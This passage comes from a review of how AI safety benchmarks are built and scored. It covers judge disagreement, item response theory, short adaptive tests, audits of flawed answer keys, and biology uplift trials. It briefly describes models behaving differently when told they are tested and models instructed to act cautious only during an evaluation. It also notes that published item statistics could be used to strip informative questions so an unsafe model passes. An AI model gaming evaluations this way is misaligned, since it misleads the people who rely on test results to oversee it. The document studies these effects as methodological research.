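*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* also had two AI judges from different companies label the same answers. The judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. One judge put the harmful compliance rate of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.11%, and the other put it at 1.12%. They disagreed mainly about answers that mixed help with a disclaimer or gave help indirectly.

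Many models had harmful compliance rates close to zero, which can lower a correlation, but a tenfold gap for a single model is hard to dismiss. The audit's manual check does not show which judge was better. One researcher reviewed 50 XSTest answers on which the judges supposedly disagreed, and agreed with the first judge on 47 and with the second on 41. At most one judge can be right about each disagreement, so the two numbers should add up to no more than 50, but they add up to 88.

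Hard requests probably draw more of these mixed answers. When a developer replaces easy items with hard ones and the harmful compliance rate rises, part of the rise may therefore come from how the judge treats borderline answers. This objection applies less to the over-refusal reversals, because the judges agreed well there.

A judge can also fail on answers unlike those it was built for. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-4B on multiple-choice science questions. Llama Guard rated 48.74% of the most accurate version's answers to safety prompts as harmful, up from 27.01% before fine-tuning. But models trained on this task often answered safety prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, so at least part of the apparent loss of safety was a loss of coherence.

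Changes to a judge's instructions seem to affect model rankings less. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the answers of six models fixed and varied the wording of the judge's prompt in 12 ways. The resulting rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. Six models form 15 pairs, so the rankings differed by less than one swapped pair on average. The safest and least safe models kept their places, and the swaps were mostly among models in the middle.

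### Fixing difficulty in advance

Another approach is to sort the items by difficulty before the experiment. Burnat and Davidson (2026) propose this in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. They write two paraphrases of each request and present it in three ways: as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, and with no context. They rank the items by how often a reference model refuses the version without context, then label the most-refused third "hard" and the least-refused third "easy", which reverses the usual meaning of "hard" in a compliance test.

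The reference model in the pilot was OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which was also one of the models under test and the only one that refused more often in the evaluation setting than in the live one. Burnat and Davidson plan to use other models as the reference in turn, to check that the difficulty levels do not reflect one model's training. Another weakness is that their procedure measures refusals at a setting where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. With two paraphrases per item, an item's refusal rate is therefore nearly always 0%, 50% or 100%, which is a coarse basis for sorting items into three levels.

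The pilot had only 20 of the planned 480 items and does not report results by difficulty, but it shows how much one item can affect the measured rate. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gave 48 harmful answers in 840 attempts, and 29 of them were to the same request. Without that request, its harmful compliance rate would fall from 5.7% to 2.4%. The choice of judge also mattered. Agreement between two judges, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.24 to 0.42, depending on the model.

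### Varying difficulty alone

Most of these experiments compare whole benchmarks, which differ in much more than difficulty. SORRY-Bench and BeaverTails-Intent cover different topics in different styles, and their designers selected the prompts in different ways. Broader comparisons have the same problem. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found no evidence that four benchmarks ranked 12 models consistently, but the benchmarks test different kinds of risk. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025), Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues found that rankings depend on the evaluation method, but the methods they compared differ in both data and scoring. These results show that the choice of benchmark matters, but not how much of the effect comes from hard items.

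Studies of other questions have used tighter designs. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* examines whether models do better on test items they may have seen in training. It compares 47 models' results on the original items and on reworded versions that test the same skill. An equivalent experiment on difficulty would take questions on one dangerous subject, with the same format and scoring rule, and sort them by difficulty using models outside the comparison. It would then test whether the models being compared rank in the same order on the easy and hard questions.

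None of these experiments varies difficulty alone in a dangerous-capability test, and such an experiment may not exist yet. Huang and colleagues came closest with their leave-one-out test, but their questions were about Taiwan. The experiment should be feasible for knowledge questions. It is more awkward for harmful requests, because making a request harder to recognise as harmful usually means changing its wording and apparent purpose. Burnat and Davidson's rules for paraphrases, for example, treat two versions of a request as equivalent only if a typical safety-trained model would make the same decision about both, which rules out any rewording that turns a refusal into an answer.

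## What item-by-item results from many models show

Testers usually publish one rate for each model and leave out which items it failed. With item-by-item results for dozens of models, researchers can estimate how difficult each item is and how far apart the models are. They do this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that underlies exams such as the GRE. This analysis is the closest substitute so far for an experiment that varies difficulty alone.

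### The two-parameter model

Recent studies of safety tests use a version of the theory with two numbers for each item. It gives the probability P that a model passes an item:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

In a compliance test, a model passes an item by responding safely, so if P is the probability of passing, the failure rate is 1 − P. The model's level, θ, is how safe it is, and the item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates models just above its difficulty from models just below it. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When θ equals b, the model passes half the time. As θ rises above b, the model passes more often, and P rises faster when a is larger. Because θ, a and b can't be observed directly, software estimates them by looking for the values that best explain the whole record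 of passes and failures.

Take two models, one with θ = 1 and a safer one with θ = 2, and items that all have a = 1.

| Difficulty of the items | Failure rate at θ = 1 | Failure rate at θ = 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = −3 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.1 points |
| b = 1.5 | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| b = 6 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.1 points |

The models are one unit apart in every row, but the gap between their failure rates is over 20 times as large at the middle difficulty as at either extreme. The relative difference also varies with difficulty. The safer model fails 63% less often on the easy items, 39% less often on the middle ones and only 1% less often on the hardest. Only the ratio of the models' odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of passing) stays constant, with the less safe model's odds 2.7 times as high in every row.

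A small gap also takes more prompts to detect. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference needs about 60 prompts per model at the middle difficulty and about 1,500 at either extreme. Making a test harder therefore helps to separate two models only until the items reach the models' level, and beyond that it increases the number of prompts needed.

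Discrimination changes the gap as well. At b = 1.5, raising a from 1 to 3 moves the two failure rates to 82% and 18%, and lowering it to 0.3 moves them to 54% and 46%. Statisticians combine difficulty and discrimination in a quantity called the item's information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

Items that carry more information give a more precise estimate of the model's level. An item's information, P(1 − P), is greatest when the model passes it half the time. For the model at θ = 1, an item with b = 1.5 carries about 13 times as much information as one with b = −3 and about 35 times as much as one with b = 6.

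These statistics can also help find flawed items. If all the items in a test measure one trait, the statistics for each item should fall within a predictable range. The method in *Fantastic Bugs* flags items outside that range for experts to review. In tests on nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions it flagged were problematic.

### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 chat models on eight benchmarks. They believe it is the largest study of this kind on safety tests. Each model answered each item once, at the setting that makes answers most repeatable, and the team scored the answers by each benchmark's prescribed method.

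The benchmarks had 5,255 items in total. The team removed unanswered items and items on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067. Removing items with identical results changes failure rates but not the models' ranking, as with the Taiwan questions. For example, if a model fails 50 of 1,000 items, removing 200 that every model passes raises its failure rate from 5% to 6.25%.

The team estimated each model's level separately on each of the eight benchmarks, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits that could account for the correlations between those levels. This part of the study used the 134 models with a valid score on every item. A single trait explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The team named the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

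HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both sets of harmful requests, largely measure the same thing. The models' levels on the two had a correlation of 0.89. Reversals like those in the fine-tuning experiments are still possible. If the levels follow a bell curve, about 15% of pairs of models would rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks, though some of those reversals would come from measurement error.

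Levels on both benchmarks were negatively correlated with levels on OR-Bench-Hard, a subset of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, with correlations between −0.77 and −0.67. A model passes OR-Bench-Hard by answering, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. When the team averaged the three benchmarks, the opposing scores partly cancelled out. After the team reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that all three measured strictness, 25 well-chosen items reproduced the models' ranking on the average much better, with the correlation rising from 0.79 to 0.96.

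The number of traits is less certain than the percentages suggest. Some statistical criteria favoured two traits over three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident only that there are at least two. The split into a third trait may also partly reflect how the team scored the answers. The team searched answers for set phrases only when scoring AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the two benchmarks behind "contextual harm". It used a language model to judge answers on all four benchmarks behind "refusal strictness". AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests, so by content it seems to belong with HarmBench.

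### Items that look informative by luck

Choosing the items with the highest estimated discrimination also leads to regression to the mean, because some of the estimates are high by luck. To measure this effect, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models at random into two halves and estimated the item parameters separately in each. Over ten random splits, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept an average of 28% of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

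Items at the extremes of difficulty are especially prone to this. Suppose 96 models take a test and only one fails a particular item. If the failure is random, it has a 1 in 96 chance of falling on the least safe model, in which case the item seems to separate that model perfectly from the rest. Among 520 such items, the number in AdvBench, about five would look perfect by chance. The fitting procedure exaggerates the problem because a steeper curve always fits a perfect split better, so the estimate of a keeps growing. When nearly all models pass or fail an item, the estimate of b can also diverge to plus or minus infinity.

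The usual remedy is regularisation, which here means giving the software a prior, a starting assumption about which values are plausible, so that an extreme estimate needs strong evidence. With priors, the top 25 items kept 68% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Part of this improvement is automatic, because a prior shrinks the inflated estimates in the first half and so leaves less to lose. The estimates became more realistic, but the team did not necessarily pick better items.

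Using only one response per item adds more random variation. When the team collected answers from the same models again, a median of 2.8% of results changed on Do-Not-Answer, another set of risky prompts, and 25% changed on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A TruthfulQA answer passes or fails based on whether a similarity score crosses a threshold, so small changes in wording can change the result.

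### Models near the top of a test

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP. One aim was to see whether it could separate models on a saturated test. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 human-written adversarial prompts, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 look similar but have estimated levels nearly five units apart.

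The two scores look less similar as failure counts, since one model failed 43 prompts and the other failed one. Much of the method's benefit here is a scale that makes such differences easy to see. It hardly changes the order of the models. On all six benchmarks, the ranking by level had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the ranking by plain score. Small gaps in level between the safest models are also weak evidence of a real difference, because one failure in 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 0.01% to about 0.6%.

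The benchmarks differ greatly in how evenly their items contribute to separating the models. Spagliardi and colleagues measured this by the coefficient of variation of discrimination (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which ranged from 0.46 on SimpleSafety, a set of 100 prompts, to 0.97 on WMDP-Bio. At the high end, a few items account for most of the separation.

### Fixed and adaptive short tests

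If most items add little, a tester could use only the informative ones, either by giving every model the same short test or by using an adaptive test that chooses items for each model. In an adaptive test, the software starts with a guess at the model's level, gives the model the most informative item for that level, updates the guess from the response, and repeats. Spagliardi and colleagues used the approach from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which is based on the premise that a hard question may be too difficult for a weak model but informative about a strong one.

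Spagliardi and colleagues set aside ten models at a time, estimated the item parameters from the rest, and checked how closely a short test reproduced the ten models' ranking on the full benchmark. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order. For the first five benchmarks, it reports the shortest test they tried on which adaptive selection reached a correlation of 0.90.

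| Benchmark | Items in full | Items in short test | Adaptive selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On HarmBench, a random set of 17 items did slightly better than the adaptive one. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection had not reached it with 3,000. Adaptive selection was ahead only on very short versions of that test (about 0.71 against 0.46 with 19 items). Only 29 models took SafetyBench, and the researchers set ten aside, which left 19 models for estimating two parameters for each of 11,435 items. Poor estimates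 could explain why adaptive selection did worse, although it kept a small lead on WMDP-Bio, which also had only 19 models.

Random selection tends to catch up with adaptive selection as a test gets longer, and on AIR-Bench it did so at around 50 items. Spagliardi and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's small number of highly discriminating items. An adaptive test soon uses them up, while a larger random sample is more likely to include some of them.

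Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar pattern with more models. Their estimates of full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard had 18% to 34% less error with ten adaptively chosen items than with ten random ones. With 25 items the reduction in error was 4% to 21%, and with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A tester who can run a few hundred items therefore has little reason to choose them by discrimination, at least for estimating a score on one of these benchmarks. Random selection also doesn't require earlier results from other models.

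### From a short test to the full test's rate

Rank correlations don't measure whether the rates are accurate. A short test could rank every model correctly and still give failure rates ten times too high. A test made of informative items will usually give rates that are far off, because models pass those items about half the time.

Suppose the full test has 900 items with b = −3 and 100 with b = 1.5. Of the same two models, the one at θ = 1 would fail 7.8% of the full test and the one at θ = 2 would fail 4.4%. A short test of only the more informative items, those with b = 1.5, would give failure rates of 62% and 38%. Dividing these rates by a fixed number would not fully correct the error, because the short test inflates the first model's rate by a factor of 7.9 and the second's by 8.6.

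Raw rates from an adaptive test are even less useful. With enough items to choose from, the software gives the model at θ = 1 items with difficulties near 1 and the model at θ = 2 items with difficulties near 2. Each model fails about half of its items, so the two look equally safe unless someone accounts for item difficulty.

One way to recover the full rate is to estimate θ from the short test, use the formula to predict the chance of failure on every item in the full test, and average the predictions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead used a spline regression, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, to predict a model's full score from its short-test score and its estimated level. They fitted the curve on three-quarters of the models for which they had both scores, tested it on the remaining quarter, and repeated this for 20 random splits. They applied the same correction to the random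 subsets, so the comparison between chosen and random items is fair.

For refusal strictness, a fixed test of 25 items had a typical error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random sets of the same size. The errors were 0.041 and 0.048 for truthfulness, and 0.065 and 0.067 for contextual harm, where careful selection barely reduced the error. The researchers' online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes the error as about 5% of a standard deviation. That seems too small, because such an error would reproduce the rankings almost perfectly, and the actual correlations were between 0.83 and 0.94. The figures are more likely errors on a score from 0 to 1, or about 4 to 7 percentage points.

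An error of that size is small enough to distinguish a model that complies with 10% of harmful requests from one that complies with 40%. It is too large for measuring a rate near 1%, unless the error is much smaller at that end of the scale. The curve also depends on the models used to fit it, so its prediction for a new model safer than all of them is an extrapolation.

Removing the uninformative items has another drawback, because a mix of easy and hard items can reveal that a model is behaving oddly. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an improbable record even if its overall rate looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on HarmBench by instructing models to be as cautious as possible during the evaluation. When the models were cautious only in the harm category where they were weakest, a check for improbable records flagged 90% of runs, with a false-alarm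 rate of 10%. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the models were cautious throughout, since their records resembled those of genuinely safer models. A short test with items of nearly equal difficulty would give such a check little information.

### Questions about dangerous knowledge

Spagliardi and colleagues count a correct answer on WMDP-Bio as unsafe, so a model that knows little has a high level. They call an item "difficult" if even these models answer it correctly, which means the "difficult" items are the easiest questions in the ordinary sense.

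The two-parameter model also fits multiple-choice questions imperfectly. It implies that an AI model with low enough ability would almost never answer correctly, but a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Guessing and the defective questions in WMDP-Bio would both make items appear less discriminating. For these reasons, and because the WMDP-Bio results come from only 29 models, the finding that a few WMDP-Bio items provide most of the information is less secure than the same finding for AIR-Bench, which 82 models took.

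*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), extends item response theory so that one item can depend on several traits. Ai2 fitted it to results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Two main traits emerged, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. WMDP scores had a correlation of 0.89 in absolute value with general reasoning and no significant correlation with safety. A model that does well on questions about dangerous biology is therefore probably capable in general, but its score is little guide to whether it would refuse to help an attacker.

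Ai2 also found that items within one benchmark can measure different things. Results on HarmBench's standard requests, such as one for a phishing email, tracked safety closely, but results on its requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics, tracked it much less closely. In WildJailbreak, results on 2,000 harmful prompts tracked safety, while results on 250 harmless ones were more closely tied to general reasoning. Changing the proportions of these items would change both the overall score and what it measures.

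For tests of dangerous biology, item-by-item results may matter most for showing where models are improving. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to study what AI can do now that it could not do before. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, but that some still distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks.

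An average over all the tasks can hide gains like these. If models already get full marks on 80% of a test, and a new model raises the success rate on the rest from 20% to 60%, the overall score rises only from 84% to 92%. Success on the difficult tasks has tripled, and a tester who had dropped them as too hard would have missed it. Higher scores on these tasks do not necessarily mean that an attack is more likely. Ellison and colleagues describe the difficult tasks as theorised to be relevant to real-world risks, so the choice of tasks assumes a link to harm that still needs evidence.

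### New models and new uses

Item parameters describe how a particular group of models responded to the items. Only the difference θ − b enters the formula, so adding 1 to every model's level (θ) and every item's difficulty (b) leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers must therefore choose the zero point, usually near the average of the models they studied. If the next group is one unit safer on average, an item that had a difficulty of 1.5 will have a difficulty of 0.5, even if the item is unchanged. To put both sets of results on one scale, designers need anchor items, which they keep in successive editions of a test.

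A shift in the zero point is easy to correct if every item's difficulty changes by the same amount, but that may not happen. Developers might train their models to refuse one kind of request, which would make those items much easier and leave the others as they were. The old difficulties would be wrong relative to one another, and a short test chosen with them might consist mostly of items that no longer distinguish between models. Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating the parameters as intrinsic properties of the items, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that future models will need their own calibration. Ai2's results have the same limitation, since all the models in its analysis came out by March 2025.

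A short test can also miss a weakness that the calibration models did not have, because safety is not a single trait. Spagliardi and colleagues give the example of a model that resists direct harmful requests but is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. If the calibration models resisted both equally well, the selection procedure would treat the two kinds of item as interchangeable and might keep only one.

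Ai2 points out that someone could use published item parameters to remove the most informative safety questions and produce a weaker test that an unsafe model could pass. A reader who did not know which questions were missing could not tell this from the score.

A short test that exactly reproduces the full benchmark's results is no better a measure than the benchmark itself. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their results do not show that any of the eight benchmarks predicts safety in deployment.

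## Item audits and human trials in dangerous-capability tests

Statistics can flag a suspicious test item, but someone still has to look at it to find out what is wrong. Auditors have done this for several well-known tests, using other AI models or subject experts. Trials with human participants instead test whether a model that scores well on the items can help a person do the work the items are meant to represent.

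### Answering WMDP-Bio without the questions

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions with four choices each, so random guessing should score 25%. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether removing certain biology texts from a model's training data keeps the model ignorant of dangerous biology. They first checked how much knowledge the questions require, and found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%.

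They then showed three models the four answer choices for each question but not the question itself. The models chose the correct answer 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12% of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, or 31.81% of the test, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing. The researchers labelled the 405 as open to shortcuts and called the other 868 the robust subset. The table shows how the models they had trained did on each part.

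| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weakly filtered | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

Dropping the shortcut questions lowered the unfiltered model's score by 9.6 percentage points. It also cut the unfiltered model's lead over the strongly filtered one from 12.9 points to 8.5, so filtering looks less effective on the robust subset. The two filtered models swapped ranks, but they are only about seven questions apart on that subset, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

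The robust figures are not necessarily the right ones, however, because the audit probably removed some questions that do measure knowledge. A model that knows biology can often tell which of four statements is true without seeing the question. On the shortcut questions, the unfiltered model beat the strongly filtered one by 24 points. Removing biology texts should have made little difference if those questions required only test-taking tricks.

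It also left some shortcuts in. The published figures imply that Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the three models at guessing from the answers alone, was right on about 34% of the robust questions. The filtered models did about as well when they could see the questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore ran another version, with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the choices. The filtered models scored at about chance level, which suggests that much of their remaining margin over chance on the multiple-choice version came from comparing answers.

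### Wrong answers in a test that models failed

An automated check for shortcuts does not show whether the answer key is correct. Checking the key usually takes experts, and the best-known audit of this kind concerns a general academic test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduces 2,500 very difficult questions in dozens of subjects, including biology and chemistry. According to *Humanity's Last Exam results* by Scale AI, a data company that helped make the exam, the makers tested the questions on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. They kept questions that the models failed, sent 13,000 to expert reviewers, and initially released 3,000.

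FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in the biology and chemistry questions of Humanity's Last Exam when it tested its agents on them. It then audited the answers with an AI agent and independent experts. Peer-reviewed literature directly conflicted with the answers to 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only questions, as quoted in the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) puts the number of questions at 321 and reports that the literature supported about half of the answers. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

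A September 2025 update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that the exam's makers responded with their own check and found an error rate of 18%. They also noted that a different way of counting expert disagreement would raise the rate on a health-related subset from 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. The dispute is therefore partly about how much disagreement makes an answer wrong. Even an 18% error rate is serious, because a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 82%.

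FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the exam. This is plausible because the makers discarded questions that models got right, and a question with a wrong answer key could survive that filter because correct answers to it were marked wrong. Expert review should have removed many of these questions, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The audit does not prove that the filter caused the errors, because it has no error rate for the discarded questions.

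SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, shows the same mechanism at a later stage, when models are good enough that only a small set of failures remains. It tests whether a model can fix real software problems, and accepts a fix if it passes automatic checks. OpenAI created the Verified version partly to remove tasks that were impossible to complete. In February 2026, it audited the 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the test. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed checks that rejected working solutions.

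That amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. If the flawed checks rejected every correct solution, a perfect model would score about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so it was already close to that limit. A harder test built from the remaining failures would have contained mostly defective items. This case concerns coding ability and provides no evidence about misuse rates, but it shows that defective items can account for most of the failures even in a set that people have already screened.

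### What "better than experts" means

Test designers often compare a model's score with human experts' scores, because a score of 40% means little by itself. The comparison depends on how the designers wrote the questions, how they scored the answers and what help the experts had.

The Virology Capabilities Test is the most prominent example. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the test's questions as practical laboratory troubleshooting problems, often with images. The designers wanted questions that draw on tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up through experience, and whose answers are not on the internet. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their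 own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the leading model did better than 94% of the virologists.

Leaving out questions that people can look up makes sense if the aim is to measure what a model adds to the internet, but it also removes much of the benefit of the experts' internet access. Zhang and colleagues report that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes to answer a question they had not seen before, and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally have more time and could ask colleagues for help.

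The scoring rule also widens the gap. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model must identify every true one to get the point. Suppose a question has six statements and the test-taker judges each one independently. An expert who is right about 78% of statements would then get about 22% of questions right, and a model that is right about 87% of statements would get about 44%. A score twice as high could therefore reflect a fairly modest advantage on each statement, so describing the model as "twice as good as an expert" would be misleading.

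A low expert score can also mean that experts disagree with the answer key. Question writers know the intended answers, so the 22.1% measures how often other specialists reached the same answers. Expert review reduces this problem but may not eliminate it, as Humanity's Last Exam showed. A comparison between a model and experts should at least use the same items for both. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for a model that it tested only on text. It leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that require images, compares the model with the experts' average of 21.1% on the rest, and warns against applying the result to the full test.

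### Expert scores on ABC-Bench

Giving experts more time removes one of these objections. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three biology tasks that involve writing code, and collected 175 person-hours of expert work for comparison. The experts had a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent experience, plus at least two years of Python programming, and could spend up to five hours on each task. On a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit, they averaged 0.33 on the first task (12 people), 0.22 on the second (13 people) and 0.20 on the third (9 people).

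Liu and colleagues report that every model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, excluding cases where a model refused to answer. On the first task, however, the published averages and percentiles imply that five experts scored 0.75 or more and the other seven scored zero or close to it. On the second, about seven of the thirteen experts scored near zero. The median expert therefore scored almost nothing on these two tasks, so a model could beat that score with very little partial credit. Several models did far better than that, and one got a perfect score on the first task, but the comparison with the median expert does not show how large the margin was.

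The experts may have failed more because of the test's format than because of the biology. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally do some of this work with dedicated design software or by hand. The researchers corrected simple syntax errors before scoring but still found programming mistakes in several submissions. They suggest letting experts use their usual tools in future, even if those differ from the models' tools. They also think early feedback would have helped the experts divide their time better.

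Refusals also complicate the models' scores. Three models refused every attempt at the second task. Liu and colleagues excluded refusals when they calculated accuracy, which is appropriate for measuring capability but doesn't measure how often models give harmful help. The model with the perfect score on the first task refused at least half of the attempts, so counting refusals as failures would have cut its score to 0.5 or less. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zeros in one part of their study, so readers can't compare scores across the two papers without checking how refusals were counted.

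### The floor effect in a laboratory trial

The experts' results on ABC-Bench show a floor effect, which occurs when a task is so difficult that most people score near zero and the scores can't distinguish people who are close to succeeding from people who are far from it. In an uplift trial, a floor effect can hide a model's help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants with little or no laboratory experience to use AI models and the internet, and 76 similar participants to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks without human guidance. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured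 what they could contribute rather than how well their safeguards worked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four participants with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). One more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost identical. The estimated ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. Because the control group had only five successes, one more or one fewer there would also have changed the ratio by about a fifth. Any other trial that reused this control group would have the same error in its comparison.

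Such a difficult outcome makes an effect hard to detect. Suppose access to a model doubles the odds of success. If 50% of people succeed without a model, 67% succeed with one, or about 13 extra successes in a group of 77. If only 6.6% succeed without a model, 12.3% succeed with one, or about four extra successes. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core sequence.

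The researchers chose the number of participants on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without a model and 40.4% with one, or about 14 and 31 people. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%, but these were also far too high. The tasks were much harder for novices than consultation and pilot testing had suggested.

The clearest sign of a benefit came from the cell-culture task, in which 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group without them. The difference was just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, it was larger (79.7% versus 62.5%) and statistically significant. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people who kept attending may differ between the groups in ways that random assignment doesn't control.

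A floor effect would explain why the benefit appeared on this task and not on the harder ones. But the models may also have been more useful for this task. In the chat transcripts, participants got good step-by-step instructions for cell culture, while the models often gave incorrect information on another core task. The trial can't separate these explanations, because the tasks differed in subject as well as difficulty.

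Measuring partial progress partly solves this problem. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the group with AI access than in the comparison group. This result is weaker than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry through. Their statistical model estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI access helped people get further.

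Hong and colleagues also combined results from all five tasks in a post-hoc analysis, which they added because low completion rates had weakened the planned one. They estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate suggests a modest benefit, but the interval includes no benefit. Its upper limit makes a very large benefit from these models unlikely for novices working under these conditions. They caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill in using them will both improve. The participants with models had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

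### Novices with models on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when the work was entirely on a computer. They compared novices with and without access to several models on eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, Humanity's Last Exam and tasks from ABC-Bench. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered most of the questions, alternating between working with models and working with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer programming tasks, usually one task each, under one condition. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

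The headline figure, that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The results varied greatly between tasks.

| Task set | Novices without models | Novices with models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
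| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not given |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not given |

The success rate without models was about as low in this study as in the laboratory trial, so a low starting rate does not always hide an effect. The effect was larger in this study, and the ten people who answered the short questions each gave many answers, while each person in the laboratory trial contributed one success or failure to the main outcome. Ten novices are still a small sample, and some of the study's participants had experience testing models or writing prompts.

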